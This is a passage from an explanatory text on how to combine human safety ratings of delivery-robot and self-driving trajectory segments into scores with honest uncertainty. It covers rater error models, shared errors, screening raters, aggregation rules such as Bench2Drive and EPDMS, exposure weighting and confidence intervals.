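|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flag | Flag | Flag | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 2 | Flag | Flag | Pass | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 3 | Flag | Pass | Flag | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| 4 and 5 | Pass | Pass | Flag | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 6 to 10 | Pass | Pass | Pass | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The starting guesses add up to 3 bad segments out of 10, so the estimated prevalence is 0.30. A flagged segments 1 to 3, whose guesses add up to 1.00 + 0.67 + 0.67 = 2.33, so A's estimated sensitivity is 2.33 / 3 = 0.78. Those three segments also account for 0.67 of the 7 expected good segments, so A's estimated false-alarm rate is 0.67 / 7 = 0.10. The same calculation gives B a sensitivity of 0.56 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, and gives C a sensitivity of 0.78 and a false-alarm rate of 0.24.

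For segment 2, the prevalence times the probability of these three answers for a bad segment is 0.30 × 0.78 × 0.56 × 0.22 = 0.029. The corresponding product for a good segment is 0.70 × 0.095 × 0.048 × 0.76 = 0.0024. The chance that segment 2 is bad is 0.029 / (0.029 + 0.0024) = 0.92. Segment 3 also has two flags, but its chance of being bad rises only to 0.84 because one flag comes from C, who often flags segments that the others pass.

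The model gives the same verdicts as a majority vote and adds a confidence for each one. Those confidences also help estimate the total number of bad segments. With the correct error rates, adding up each segment's probability of being bad gives 50 bad segments out of the delivery robot's 1,000, whereas counting majority verdicts gives 46.

### When the model fails

If the rounds continue on the ten segments, A's estimated sensitivity rises from 0.78 to 0.89, 0.95 and 0.98, then towards 1, while A's estimated false-alarm rate falls towards 0. These estimates imply that A never makes a mistake, but ten segments are far too few to support that conclusion.

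More data help, but only a small part of the data is useful when hazards are rare. Even if the operator knew which 50 segments were bad, a rater's measured sensitivity of 0.70 on them would have a 95% interval from about 0.57 to 0.83. If 100 crowd workers each contributed 30 of the 3,000 ratings, each would see 1.5 bad segments on average, too few for any method to distinguish the observant workers from the rest.

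Graded answers add unknowns to the full model, which has L(L − 1) per rater for L possible labels. A scale from 0 to 3 needs 12, compared with 2 for a yes-or-no answer. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns that the full model often overfits small datasets and describes simpler versions, the simplest of which uses one accuracy figure per rater. A single figure would suit the delivery robot badly because its raters miss bad segments six times as often as they wrongly flag good ones.

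The model also assumes that raters' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. With three raters and yes-or-no answers, the operator can't check this assumption from the ratings. The eight possible combinations of answers supply seven free numbers, and the model uses all of them to estimate the prevalence and the six error rates. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* explains that, for laboratory tests, analysts need more than three tests to check for correlated errors.

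### Errors that all raters share

Suppose a parked van hides the danger in 10 of the 50 bad segments, so no rater flags them. If each rater has a sensitivity of 0.875 on the other 40, each rater's sensitivity over all 50 is still 0.70.

| Number of raters | Majority, independent errors | Majority, ten hidden hazards | Any flag, independent errors | Any flag, ten hidden hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
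| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Very many | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

No number of raters raises sensitivity above 0.80. If the raters shared every error, three of them would do no better than one.

Dietrich and List (2002) prove in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* that when all jurors see the same evidence, a larger jury only comes closer to the best interpretation of that evidence, so the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. In their example of misleading evidence, the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime. Classical theory holds that a large enough jury of fairly competent people will almost certainly reach the right verdict, but this requires each juror's vote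 to depend separately on the truth, as if each had seen the crime from a different place.

Raters who watch the same clip are like that jury, so a second camera would help more with the ten hidden hazards than any number of extra raters. Shared errors can also lead raters to overestimate the danger, for instance if a camera lens makes every pedestrian look closer than they were.

The radiologists' results suggest that shared errors are common even among experts, presumably because some mammograms were hard for everybody. On average, a single reader recalled 76.2% of patients with cancer and 33.6% of those without. If errors had been independent, a simple majority of five such readers would have recalled 91% of patients with cancer and 21% of those without. Wolf and colleagues' groups of five recalled 86.1% of patients with cancer when the quorum was tuned to keep false alarms near 33.6%.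 When it was tuned to keep detection near 76.2%, false alarms fell only to 22.6%.

Dawid and Skene's method is very vulnerable to this problem because it treats agreement as a sign of skill. In the van example, it would count the ten segments with hidden hazards as good ones that everyone correctly passed. It would then report that 96% of segments are acceptable and estimate each rater's sensitivity at about 0.875.

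Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, used simulated medical tests to measure the effect of wrongly assuming that tests make errors independently. Each simulated dataset had 500 people and five tests. Four of the tests tended to miss the same infected patients, and the fifth made its errors independently. When the researchers fitted a model that assumed independence for all five, the estimates were worst for the fifth test. The model underestimated that test's specificity, and the 95% intervals contained the true value in only 8.3% of the datasets.

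Among people rating robot trajectories, the equivalent would be a rater with a better screen who spots hazards the others can't see. The model would count many of those flags as false alarms and give that rater's objections less weight.

Keddie and colleagues recommend a model that allows for shared errors even if the analyst only suspects them, because it loses little precision when there are none. Their most general version failed to settle on reliable estimates in up to 13% of simulations. Assuming independent errors was still much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth, as an operator does when taking a senior rater's answers as final. When there are enough raters, they also suggest comparing how often each combination of answers occurs with how often the model predicts it. The model that assumed independence fitted worst on real data from 320 patients with suspected melioidosis,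 a bacterial infection.

### Screening out raters

An operator can also remove raters before combining their labels. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues, whose human scores for robot navigation appeared in the first chapter, did this for their dataset, SocNavData2026. Using a slider, 49 people scored 6,481 trajectories. Each survey included 15 control questions, five of which appeared twice. The researchers first dropped everyone who had not answered all the control questions, which left 34 people.

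They then measured consistency with quadratically weighted kappa. For each control question, they averaged the scores of the raters whose agreement with their own repeated answers was above 0.4. They removed anyone whose self-agreement was below 0.1 or whose agreement with those averages was below 0.2. Eight people failed the first test and six failed the second. The final dataset has 22 raters and 4,402 scored trajectories, so screening removed more than half of the people and about a third of the scores.

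The researchers used both tests because five repeated questions give little information about one person. A small change in one answer can change self-agreement a lot, and a strict limit on self-agreement alone would have removed too many raters. The researchers say their method keeps people who broadly share the group's opinion despite small inconsistencies, and makes the ratings more reliable and representative by filtering out "erratic and atypical ratings".

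An erratic rater, who contradicts their own answers, adds noise, but an atypical rater, who consistently disagrees with the average, may have a stricter standard. Removing an atypical rater raises agreement among the rest, whether or not that rater was wrong. For example, dropping rater 4, the self-consistent dissenter among the four raters in the previous chapter, would raise the average kappa for "did not disturb anyone" from 0.70 to 0.80 without making any of the remaining labels more accurate.

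Agreement among the 22 raters left after the SocNavData2026 screening can't serve as evidence that the scores are reliable, because the screening selected them partly for agreement. There is still a case for excluding raters with a kappa below 0.2, since that threshold is low and a rater below it is very unlikely to have been judging the same thing as the rest.

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested filters of this kind on two datasets whose creators had identified careless or dishonest raters by other means. In one, 123 people had each rated the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations, and 19 of them counted as spammers. The researchers scored each rater by average kappa with the others, or by one of two more elaborate methods, and removed the lowest scorers first.

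The spam filters worked best when they removed fewer than 5% of raters. When they removed more, they all moved the average ratings away from those of the genuine raters, often because they removed people who merely disagreed with the others. Most spammers answered much like everyone else. Those who stood out tended to give the same answer every time, and filters designed to catch random clicking were poor at detecting them.

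Raters who always give the same answer are especially hard to catch when nearly every segment is acceptable. Rater A agrees with rater B on 88.9% of segments, but would agree with someone who always pressed "acceptable" on 91.75%. An operator who screened by raw agreement would keep that person and might remove B. Kappa would at least give that person a score of zero.

### Disagreement as noise or as information

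Majority voting, adjudication and the Dawid–Skene model all assume that each segment has one right answer. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a study of unstated premises in arguments, argues that disagreement on matters of interpretation may reflect real ambiguity instead of error. If so, there is a reason to keep the disagreement, which someone who considers it error would want to remove before it distorts the result.

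How to combine labels for a segment of a robot's trajectory depends on what raters were asked. Whether a wheel touched a foot is a matter of fact, so raters can be wrong about it. Any honest answer to "Would you have felt safe there?" is correct. "Did the robot put anyone at undue risk?" involves both fact and opinion, because raters can misjudge the distance and can also disagree about how much risk is undue.

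Suppose the operator's pavement panel of 30 people includes six wheelchair users, and all six say they would not have felt safe in a segment that the other 24 found fine. A majority vote labels the segment "acceptable", with 80% in favour. The result would be the same if the six objectors had nothing in common, but the operator would need to respond differently.

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) designed NUTMEG to keep this kind of disagreement while removing careless answers. It resembles Dawid and Skene's model, except that each item can have a different true label for each group of raters. It therefore treats dissent as a real view when a rater's group shares it, and as noise when the rater is alone. They tested it on simulated data with 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, and five ratings for each of 500 items. As the groups differed on more items, majority voting and four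 established models became steadily worse at recovering the minority's labels, while NUTMEG recovered most of them.

The test favours NUTMEG because the simulated people behaved as the model assumes. Everyone in a group held the same opinion unless they answered carelessly, whereas real wheelchair users don't all agree about robots. The operator also has to decide beforehand which groups matter, and if there are too few minority ratings per item, it is hard to tell a shared view from carelessness.

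Publishing the distribution of ratings is simpler and requires no theory of why raters disagree. *DICES Dataset* (2023), the source of the chatbot ratings that Fleisig and colleagues filtered, gives individual answers as well as combined ones. In one set of 36,400 ratings, just over 60% were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure". A single verdict per conversation would not have shown how divided the raters were, and Fleisig and colleagues could not have used it to test their filters.

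The delivery robot's operator could publish four counts next to the majority figure of 95.4%: 816 segments with no flags, 138 with one, 29 with two and 17 with flags from all three raters. A city official who cares most about missed hazards could use these counts to calculate the "any flag" figure of 81.6%, and a competitor's engineer could apply their own company's rule.

The counts would not show why raters disagreed. In this invented example, every disagreement comes from a rater's error, but the counts would be the same if the 167 disputed segments reflected different views of acceptable risk. The repeated clips and written reasons in the operator's protocol can help distinguish errors from differences in judgement. Wang and colleagues describe a safety-rating protocol in which raters justify their grades and an arbitrator reviews disagreements before setting the final label. If the operator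 keeps the original answers and reasons after such a review, readers who disagree with the arbitrator can use them to reach their own verdict.

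## How do segment verdicts become one score for a trajectory or a robot?

Once each of the delivery robot's 1,000 segments has a verdict, the operator has to combine the verdicts into a score for each trajectory or for the whole robot. The rule for combining them matters even if every verdict is right, because different rules can give 50%, 95% or 99% for the same recordings.

To isolate the effect of the rule, assume for now that the raters make no errors and flag exactly the 50 bad segments. Each contains one 3-second near miss. On the protocol's severity scale, 40 near misses are grade 1, eight are grade 2 and two are grade 3. The robot averages 1 metre per second, so its 100 trajectories cover 15 km in 4 hours and 10 minutes.

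### Six rules for the same robot

The last two columns compare two ways the 50 bad segments could be distributed. They could fall in 50 different trajectories or fill five trajectories completely.

| Rule | Calculation | Spread over 50 trajectories | Filling 5 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of acceptable segments | 950 of 1,000 | 95% | 95% |
| Share of time without a near miss | 14,850 of 15,000 seconds | 99% | 99% |
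| Worst segment decides | Share of trajectories with no bad segment | 50% | 95% |
| Severity-weighted sum | 1, 5 or 25 points for grades 1, 2 and 3 | 130 points | 130 points |
| Multiplied penalties | Start each trajectory at 100, multiply by 0.7 for each near miss, then average | 85 | 95 |
| Event rate | 50 near misses in 4.17 hours | 12 per hour | 12 per hour |

The segment fraction is 95% in both cases. In the first, half of all trajectories endanger someone. In the second, 95 trajectories have no bad segments and five are bad throughout, perhaps because of one broken sensor. If the bad segments were scattered at random, about 60% of trajectories would be clean, so an operator who publishes the fraction of clean trajectories alongside the segment fraction also shows how concentrated the faults are.

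The rules also differ in whether good behaviour can offset a dangerous moment. It can under the first two rules, where a robot with nineteen uneventful segments for every near miss still has a segment fraction of 95%. Under the worst-segment rule, a trajectory with one bad segment counts as bad however good its other segments are. But the robot's overall score under this rule is the share of its trajectories that are clean, which is an average, so clean trajectories still offset dangerous ones.

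Acceptable segments add nothing to a severity-weighted sum, so they can't offset unsafe ones. But the sum grows with the hours of recording, and if an operator divides it by those hours to compare two robots, uneventful driving lowers the score. The sum also trades one kind of harm against another, so someone has to justify the weights. With the invented weights above, two life-threatening near misses count as much as 50 minor ones.

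Uneventful hours can dilute event rates in the same way. Event rates also require a rule for when an event ends. If the robot weaves through a crowd throughout each bad trajectory, the operator could count 50 events and report 12 per hour, or count five and report 1.2 per hour.

### The effect of segment length

Suppose the operator cuts the same recordings differently and counts each near miss in the segment where it begins.

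| Segment length | Number of segments | Acceptable, near misses spread over 50 trajectories | Acceptable, near misses in 5 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 s (whole trajectory) | 100 | 50% | 95% |
| 30 s | 500 | 90% | 95% |
| 15 s | 1,000 | 95% | 95% |
| 7.5 s | 2,000 | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| 5 s | 3,000 | 98.3% | 98.3% |

Halving the 15-second segments halves the unacceptable share, from 5% to 2.5%, even though the robot hasn't changed, because each near miss is short and falls in only one of the two halves. If the danger lasted the full 15 seconds, both halves would be unacceptable and the share would stay at 5%. The event rate is 12 per hour in every row. A segment fraction published without the segment length is close to meaningless.

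Changing the segment length may affect robots' scores more than their ranking. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) scored the comfort of simulated automated cars by dividing each route into equal segments and accepting a segment only if every video frame in it met the comfort limits. Using 50, 20 or 10 segments instead of 100 changed the scores considerably but not the ranking of the cars they checked.

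Scoring by segment and scoring by trajectory can rank two robots differently. Suppose one robot has 60 bad segments that fill six trajectories, and another has 50 bad segments, each in a different trajectory. The first robot scores slightly worse by 15-second segments (94% against 95%) but far better by whole trajectories (94% against 50%).

### How false alarms build up

When raters make errors, the worst-segment rule fails some faultless trajectories. A rater with a specificity of 0.95 passes all ten segments of a faultless trajectory with probability 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60, and so fails 40% of faultless trajectories. A majority vote of three such raters wrongly flags only about 0.7% of good segments, but over ten segments it still fails 7% of faultless trajectories.

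The 7% figure assumes that the operator first takes the majority verdict for each segment. If each rater instead fails any trajectory in which they flagged a segment, and the operator then takes the majority of the three trajectory verdicts, 35% of faultless trajectories fail. The rate is higher because two raters who mistakenly flag different segments are enough to fail a trajectory, even though no segment has two flags.

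| | True share of clean trajectories | One rater | Majority for each segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad segments spread over 50 trajectories | 50% | 39% | 57% |
| Bad segments filling 5 trajectories | 95% | 57% | 88% |

The majority rule makes the first robot look better than it is and the second look worse. For the first robot, overlooking a single near miss is often enough to clear a bad trajectory. For the second, raters are very unlikely to overlook all ten bad segments in a trajectory, but they can raise false alarms on any of its 95 faultless trajectories.

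Longer runs make this worse. With the same three raters and 15-second segments, a faultless half-hour run has 120 segments and fails with probability 58%. The worst-segment rule is therefore unfair to robots that make long trips, unless somebody checks each flagged segment before failing the run. If the senior rater from the previous chapter did this for the delivery robot, they would have only about 46 clips to review. Fewer than one faultless trajectory in a thousand would fail, but the share of bad segments caught would drop from 78% to 71%.

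In *ProcVLM*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2026) applied a strict rule of this kind to real robot recordings, but to check annotations rather than safety. An AI model divided recordings of robot arms into subtasks and described each one, and reviewers compared the results with the videos. They rejected the whole trajectory if any description was wrong or any boundary was more than a second off.

| Source of recordings | Trajectories reviewed | Passed |
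|---|---|---|
| DROID | 55,864 | 33.4% |
| OXE | 31,560 | 76.6% |
| Table30 | 2,962 | 43.4% |
| Others | 2,079 | 75.8% |
| All | 92,465 | 49.4% |

Of the trajectories, 45,716 (49.4%) passed, but the share of correct annotations could be much higher. If each trajectory had ten items to check and errors were independent, a 49.4% pass rate would mean that 93% of the items were correct. Feng and colleagues still used the rejected trajectories for the first stage of training because much of the annotation in them may be sound. They report that trajectories in Table30 often failed because errors accumulated in longer recordings, and that those in DROID often failed because task instructions were missing or vague.

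### Bench2Drive multiplies penalties

Multiplying penalties is a compromise between averaging and letting the worst moment decide. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Bench2Drive*, use it to score automated cars on 220 short simulated routes. Each route's score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for every infraction, and the Driving Score is the average over all routes:

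Driving Score = average of (route completion × p₁ × p₂ × …)

*SafeDrive* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) lists the factors, which include 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. A car that finishes its route but hits a pedestrian scores 100 × 0.50 = 50, the same as a car that drives half the route faultlessly and then stops. A car that finishes after running two red lights scores 100 × 0.70 × 0.70 = 49, one point less than the car that hit the pedestrian.

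Progress can thus partly offset a collision. *DriveHierarchy* (2026), a benchmark that also multiplies its terms, penalizes collisions much more heavily. A pedestrian collision reduces the event part of its safety term to zero, and a vehicle collision multiplies that part by 0.2.

On a long route, multiplication can also give a car a higher score for stopping early than for finishing. Suppose a car runs a red light at the end of every tenth of its route. It scores 100 × 0.7¹⁰ = 2.8 if it finishes, but 30 × 0.7² = 14.7 if it stops just before the third light. *SimLingo* (2025), which introduces a driving model, describes this flaw in the score that Bench2Drive adapted, and reports that Bench2Drive's routes are too short for it to occur.

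Two versions of the Driving Score are in use. According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), one multiplies the score by 0.70 when a car drives too slowly, while the other leaves speed out and reports it separately as "Efficiency". The second version gives systematically higher scores for the same car. A safety score can reasonably leave out speed, but only if readers look at both numbers. *SimLingo* reports that an earlier competition had no penalty for low speed, and most cars drove very slowly because that made driving easier.

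Bench2Drive also applies the worst-segment rule in its Success Rate, the share of routes that a car completes in time without any infraction. A car that hits a pedestrian on 10 of the 220 routes and drives the rest perfectly has a Success Rate of 95.5% and a Driving Score of 97.7.

### EPDMS separates hard terms from soft ones

The Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS) comes from NAVSIM, a benchmark that checks a car's planned path for the next four seconds against recorded traffic. The score treats some faults as disqualifying and averages the rest.

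| Term | What it checks | Values | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC | No collision that is the car's fault | 0, ½ or 1 | Multiplier |
| DAC | Stays on the drivable area | 0 or 1 | Multiplier |
| DDC | Drives in the right direction | 0, ½ or 1 | Multiplier |
| TLC | Obeys traffic lights | 0 or 1 | Multiplier |
| EP | Progress | 0 to 1 | Weight 5 |
| TTC | Keeps enough time to a possible collision | 0 or 1 | Weight 5 |
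| LK | Keeps to its lane | 0 or 1 | Weight 2 |
| HC and EC | Moves smoothly (two checks) | 0 or 1 each | Weight 2 each |

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 LK + 2 HC + 2 EC) / 16

A car that makes 80% of the possible progress and strays from its lane, but passes every other check, scores (4 + 5 + 0 + 2 + 2) / 16 = 0.81. If it also runs a red light, it scores 0 regardless of its other results.

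In EPDMS, a near miss is only a soft fault. An otherwise perfect plan scores 11/16 = 0.69 if it fails the TTC check, and the same if the car never moves. A plan that keeps a safe distance but makes half the progress, leaves its lane and fails both smoothness checks scores 0.47. EPDMS therefore ranks the near miss above the safe but clumsy plan. A team adapting this structure for a delivery robot would have to decide whether near misses belong among the multipliers.

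EPDMS also accounts for context by counting a term as 1 for the car if the human driver in the recording scored 0 on it. This avoids penalizing the car for crossing a line to pass a stopped truck when the human did too, but it also removes the penalty for copying bad driving. NAVSIM's maintainers later corrected how the software applies this rule, and *DriveFuture* (2026) marks scores from the earlier version with an asterisk because they are not directly comparable.

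The benchmark calculates a score for each scene and then averages the scores. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) points out, for the older version of the score, that multiplying the average of each term gives a different answer. Suppose that across two scenes a car causes one collision and leaves the road once. If both faults occur in the same scene, that scene scores 0 and the other scores at best 1, so the average is at most 0.5. If each scene has one of the faults, both score 0. The averages of NC and DAC are both 0.5 in either case, so they can't distinguish the two cases, just as the segment fraction can't distinguish 50 bad trajectories from five.

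Averaging over scenes also lets better progress in some scenes offset collisions in others, which the multipliers prevent within a single scene. Kim and colleagues report that their system caused 61 collisions in 12,146 scenes and had an EPDMS of 87.5 out of 100. Even if all 61 scenes scored 0, the collisions lowered the average by at most about half a point. A gain of about 1.6 points in average progress would make up for that.

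### Weighting by exposure

Suppose the operator leaves the recorder running while the robot waits in an empty depot, which adds 1,000 idle segments. The acceptable fraction rises from 95% to 97.5%, and the event rate falls from 12 per hour to 6. The rate per kilometre stays at 3.3, because a parked robot covers no distance.

Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found this effect in Bench2Drive's comfort score, which was the share of one-second segments that met the comfort limits. A stationary car meets all the limits, so the segments in which a car was stuck counted as comfortable. Across eight driving models, the correlation between comfort and time spent stationary was 0.97. VAD was stationary 48% of the time and scored 46 for comfort, while SparseDriveV2 was stationary 7% of the time and scored 8.

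Part of the problem was a bug that failed nearly all segments in which a car was moving. Fixing it reduced the correlation only to 0.66. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues then divided routes by distance instead of time, which reduced it to 0.06 and put SparseDriveV2 ahead of VAD, 50 to 37. They acknowledge that the new method was designed to remove this dependence, so the low correlation doesn't prove that it measures comfort better.

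Dividing by distance would suit a delivery robot less well, because a robot that blocks a ramp for five minutes covers no distance and the whole episode would fall into a single stretch. The operator could keep time-based segments and leave out those with nobody within, say, 10 metres of the robot.

When trajectories differ in length, the choice between pooling segments and averaging trajectories also affects the combined score. Suppose one trajectory has 2 segments and another has 20, and each contains one bad segment. Pooling weights every segment equally and gives 20 out of 22, or 91% acceptable. Averaging the two trajectories' own fractions, 50% and 95%, weights every trajectory equally and gives 72.5%.

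Many datasets deliberately contain a larger share of difficult moments than ordinary operation does. Jia and colleagues spread their 220 routes evenly over 44 kinds of scenario, partly because about three quarters of nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, is driving straight ahead. NAVSIM leaves out long stretches of standing still or driving at constant speed, according to *A Unified Candidate Set with Scene-Adaptive Refinement via Diffusion* (2026). For DriveJudge, Sun and colleagues looked for moments at which human drivers scored badly on automatic rules. Annotators judged 15.3% of the resulting two-second windows, and 23.3% of those in the test set, to be driving failures. Because the windows were selected this way, these percentages don't estimate how often people drive badly.

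Selecting hard cases is sensible for finding faults, but a score meant to represent deployment then needs weights. The operator calculates the acceptable fraction for each kind of situation, multiplies it by that situation's share of real operating time, and adds up the results. Suppose 6 of the delivery robot's 600 segments from quiet pavements are bad, and 44 of its 400 segments from busy crossings are bad. The acceptable fractions are 99% and 89%.

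| Place of deployment | Time on quiet pavements | Time at busy crossings | Weighted acceptable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 60% | 40% | 95% |
| Suburb | 90% | 10% | 98% |
| City centre | 30% | 70% | 92% |

The weights can also depend on the robot's own behaviour. In a harder NAVSIM test, a car's first plan leads to several follow-up scenes. *CodeWAM* (2026) explains that scenes count for more if they start closer to where the plan ended. With the benchmark's settings, a scene that starts 0.2 metres away has about five times the weight of one that starts 0.6 metres away. If the car scores 0.9 in the near scene and 0.3 in the far one, the weighted average is 0.80, compared with an unweighted average of 0.60. The test then multiplies the weighted average by the first plan's score, so a good recovery can't fully make up for a bad start.

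Even with correct weights, a serious danger can barely change the total score. If the robot spends 0.1% of its time outside schools at closing time, and half of those segments are bad, they lower the acceptable fraction by only 0.05 percentage points. The operator should report such a situation separately.

### Which rule answers which question

| Question | Suitable rule |
|---|---|
| What share of the clips did raters accept? | Share of acceptable segments, with the segment length |
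| For how much of its working time is the robot free of near misses? | Share of time, excluding idle stretches |
| How likely is a trip to pass without a near miss? | Share of trajectories with no bad segment, after a check of flagged segments |
| How often will the robot endanger someone in this district? | Events per hour or kilometre, weighted for the district |
| Which software version causes less harm on the same routes? | Severity-weighted sum, with task success alongside |
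| Which version best balances getting there and avoiding faults? | Multiplied penalties, with each factor published |
| Has the robot done anything that should keep it off the street? | A veto for any grade 3 event |

Under the veto, no amount of good behaviour in any trajectory can offset a life-threatening near miss. Good behaviour can't offset one in an undivided severity-weighted sum either, but a software version can make up for a serious near miss in that sum by having fewer minor ones. The delivery robot would fail the veto because of two near misses in more than four hours of recording. A veto becomes harder to pass the longer the operator records, so it must specify how many hours to record, or an operator could pass by recording less.

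## How uncertain is the reported fraction of acceptable behaviour?

An operator who records for only four hours may miss the robot's worst moments. If we again assume that every verdict is right, the delivery robot's 95% is exact for its 1,000 recorded segments. But a city deciding whether to allow the robot wants to know about next month's trips, and another 100 trajectories would probably have given a somewhat different figure. A confidence interval shows how much the figure might vary. If the operator repeated the whole recording many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the robot's true acceptable fraction.

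### Intervals near 100%

The textbook 95% confidence interval for a fraction p from n independent trials is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). This formula works well for fractions near one half but poorly near 100%, where safety scores tend to lie. Suppose the delivery robot's two life-threatening near misses happened in different trajectories, so 98 of the 100 trajectories had none. The formula gives 0.98 ± 1.96 × √(0.98 × 0.02/100), or 95.3% to 100.7%, but a fraction can't exceed 100%. If none of the 100 trajectories had contained such a near miss, the formula would give an interval from 100% to 100%, even though 100 trajectories can't prove that the robot never endangers anyone's life.

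The formula goes wrong because it calculates the spread from the observed fraction. A robot with a true share of 94% would give more variable results than one with 98%, and the formula ignores this. Wilson's interval goes through the possible true shares instead. It keeps each one that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed fraction, using the standard error that belongs to that share. With z = 1.96, its two ends are

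(2np + z² ± z√(4np(1 − p) + z²)) / (2(n + z²))

For 98 out of 100, this is (199.84 ± 6.70) / 207.68, or 93.0% to 99.4%.

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact probabilities. If 98 of 100 trajectories are clean, the lower end of the interval is the true share of clean trajectories at which 98 or more out of 100 would be clean 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the true share at which 98 or fewer would be clean 2.5% of the time.

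| Method | 98 of 100 trajectories clean | 100 of 100 clean |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook formula | 95.3% to 100.7% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 93.0% to 99.4% | 96.3% to 100% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 93.0% to 99.8% | 96.4% to 100% |

Clopper–Pearson intervals contain the true share at least 95% of the time, whatever that share is, but they are usually wider than necessary. Wilson intervals are narrower on average, but for some values of the true share they contain it slightly less than 95% of the time. For a public safety claim, the Clopper–Pearson guarantee justifies the extra width.

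There is a shortcut for recordings in which nothing went wrong. If the true rate of unacceptable trajectories is q, the chance of seeing none in n independent trajectories is (1 − q)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when q is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. By this "rule of three", no unacceptable run in 100 independent trajectories still allows a true rate of about 3% at 95% confidence. A fleet that makes 1,000 trips a day could have 30 unacceptable ones a day and still have a 5% chance of producing such a clean record. (The table gives 96.4% instead of 97% because a two-sided interval allows for error in both directions.)

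### Segments from the same trajectory

These formulas assume independent trials, but segments from one trajectory tend to resemble each other. The textbook formula gives a margin of ±1.4 percentage points for the 950 acceptable segments out of 1,000, which does not account for this resemblance. The intraclass correlation ρ measures how alike the segments are. It is 0 if segments from one trajectory are no more alike than segments from different trajectories, and 1 if every trajectory is entirely acceptable or entirely unacceptable.

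With m segments per trajectory, clustering multiplies the variance of the fraction by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For m = 10 and ρ = 0.3, this is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 1,000 segments then give the same precision as about 270 independent ones, and the margin of error grows by a factor of √3.7, from ±1.4 to ±2.6 points.

| ρ | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent segments | Margin around 95% |
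|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | ±1.4 points |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 526 | ±1.9 points |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 270 | ±2.6 points |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | ±4.3 points |

Cutting the trajectories into shorter segments adds very little information. If the operator cut each trajectory into 30 segments of 5 seconds and ρ stayed at 0.3, the resulting 3,000 segments would carry as much information as about 309 independent ones. With that ρ, 100 trajectories can't carry more information than 100/0.3, or about 333, independent segments, however short the segments are. The same caution applies to DriveJudge, whose short windows come from longer labelled segments.

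Resampling whole trajectories, the method that gave an interval for kappa, accounts for clustering without an estimate of ρ. The operator follows the same steps but calculates the acceptable fraction, rather than kappa, from each draw.

The margin around 95% differs between the two versions of the delivery robot from the previous chapter. If the 50 bad segments fall in 50 different trajectories, the margin is only about ±1.0 point, because every trajectory scores either 90% or 100%. If they fill five trajectories, it is about ±4.3 points, because the result depends on how many of those five come up in each draw.

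Whole trajectories can also resemble each other. For example, a wet camera may affect all ten runs on a rainy afternoon, in which case the operator should resample whole days instead of individual trajectories. Resampling can't help when no trajectory contains a failure, because every draw then gives 100%, so the operator needs Clopper–Pearson or the rule of three.

### Why 3,000 ratings are not 3,000 trials

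Three raters judged each of the delivery robot's segments, and treating all 3,000 ratings as independent by using n = 3,000 in the formula would give a margin of ±0.8 points, which is too narrow. If the raters never made a mistake, the second and third would always agree with the first, and their 2,000 ratings would add no information about the robot. With thirty such raters, the same calculation would give ±0.2 points from the same driving data.

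Real raters make mistakes, so extra ratings make each verdict more trustworthy, but they don't show how the robot would behave on another street. The analyst should first combine the ratings into 1,000 verdicts and then allow for clustering by trajectory.

The choice of raters is a separate source of uncertainty. Resampling trajectories is enough to support a claim that three named raters accepted 95% of segments. To claim that people in general would accept 95%, the analyst also has to resample raters, because another group might answer differently. Each resampling round then draws both trajectories and raters, and combines only the drawn raters' answers for the drawn trajectories.

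Resampling the raters with replacement doesn't work with three raters and a majority vote. In 21 of the 27 possible draws, one rater appears at least twice and decides every verdict alone. With the error rates used in earlier chapters, a single rater passes 91.8% of segments on average and the majority passes 95.4%, so most of the resampled scores would cluster around the single-rater figure. With so few raters, publishing each person's own acceptable fraction is more informative.

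The pavement panel of 30 people is large enough for resampling. If the share of clips each person accepts has a standard deviation of 10 points across the panel, the choice of people alone adds a margin of about ±3.6 points to the panel's average, however many clips each person watches.

### Comparing two robots

For an engineer, the more useful question is often whether version B would do better than version A, and this is hard to answer with small samples. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* compares two control programs that had to place an energy bar on a tray. The evaluator ran each program 20 times, twice from each of 10 starting arrangements, and used an image overlay to put the objects back in the same places. Program A succeeded 13 times and program B 14 times. If we treat the runs as independent, the Wilson intervals are 43% to 82% for A and 48% to 85% for B. The researchers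 could not say which program was better.

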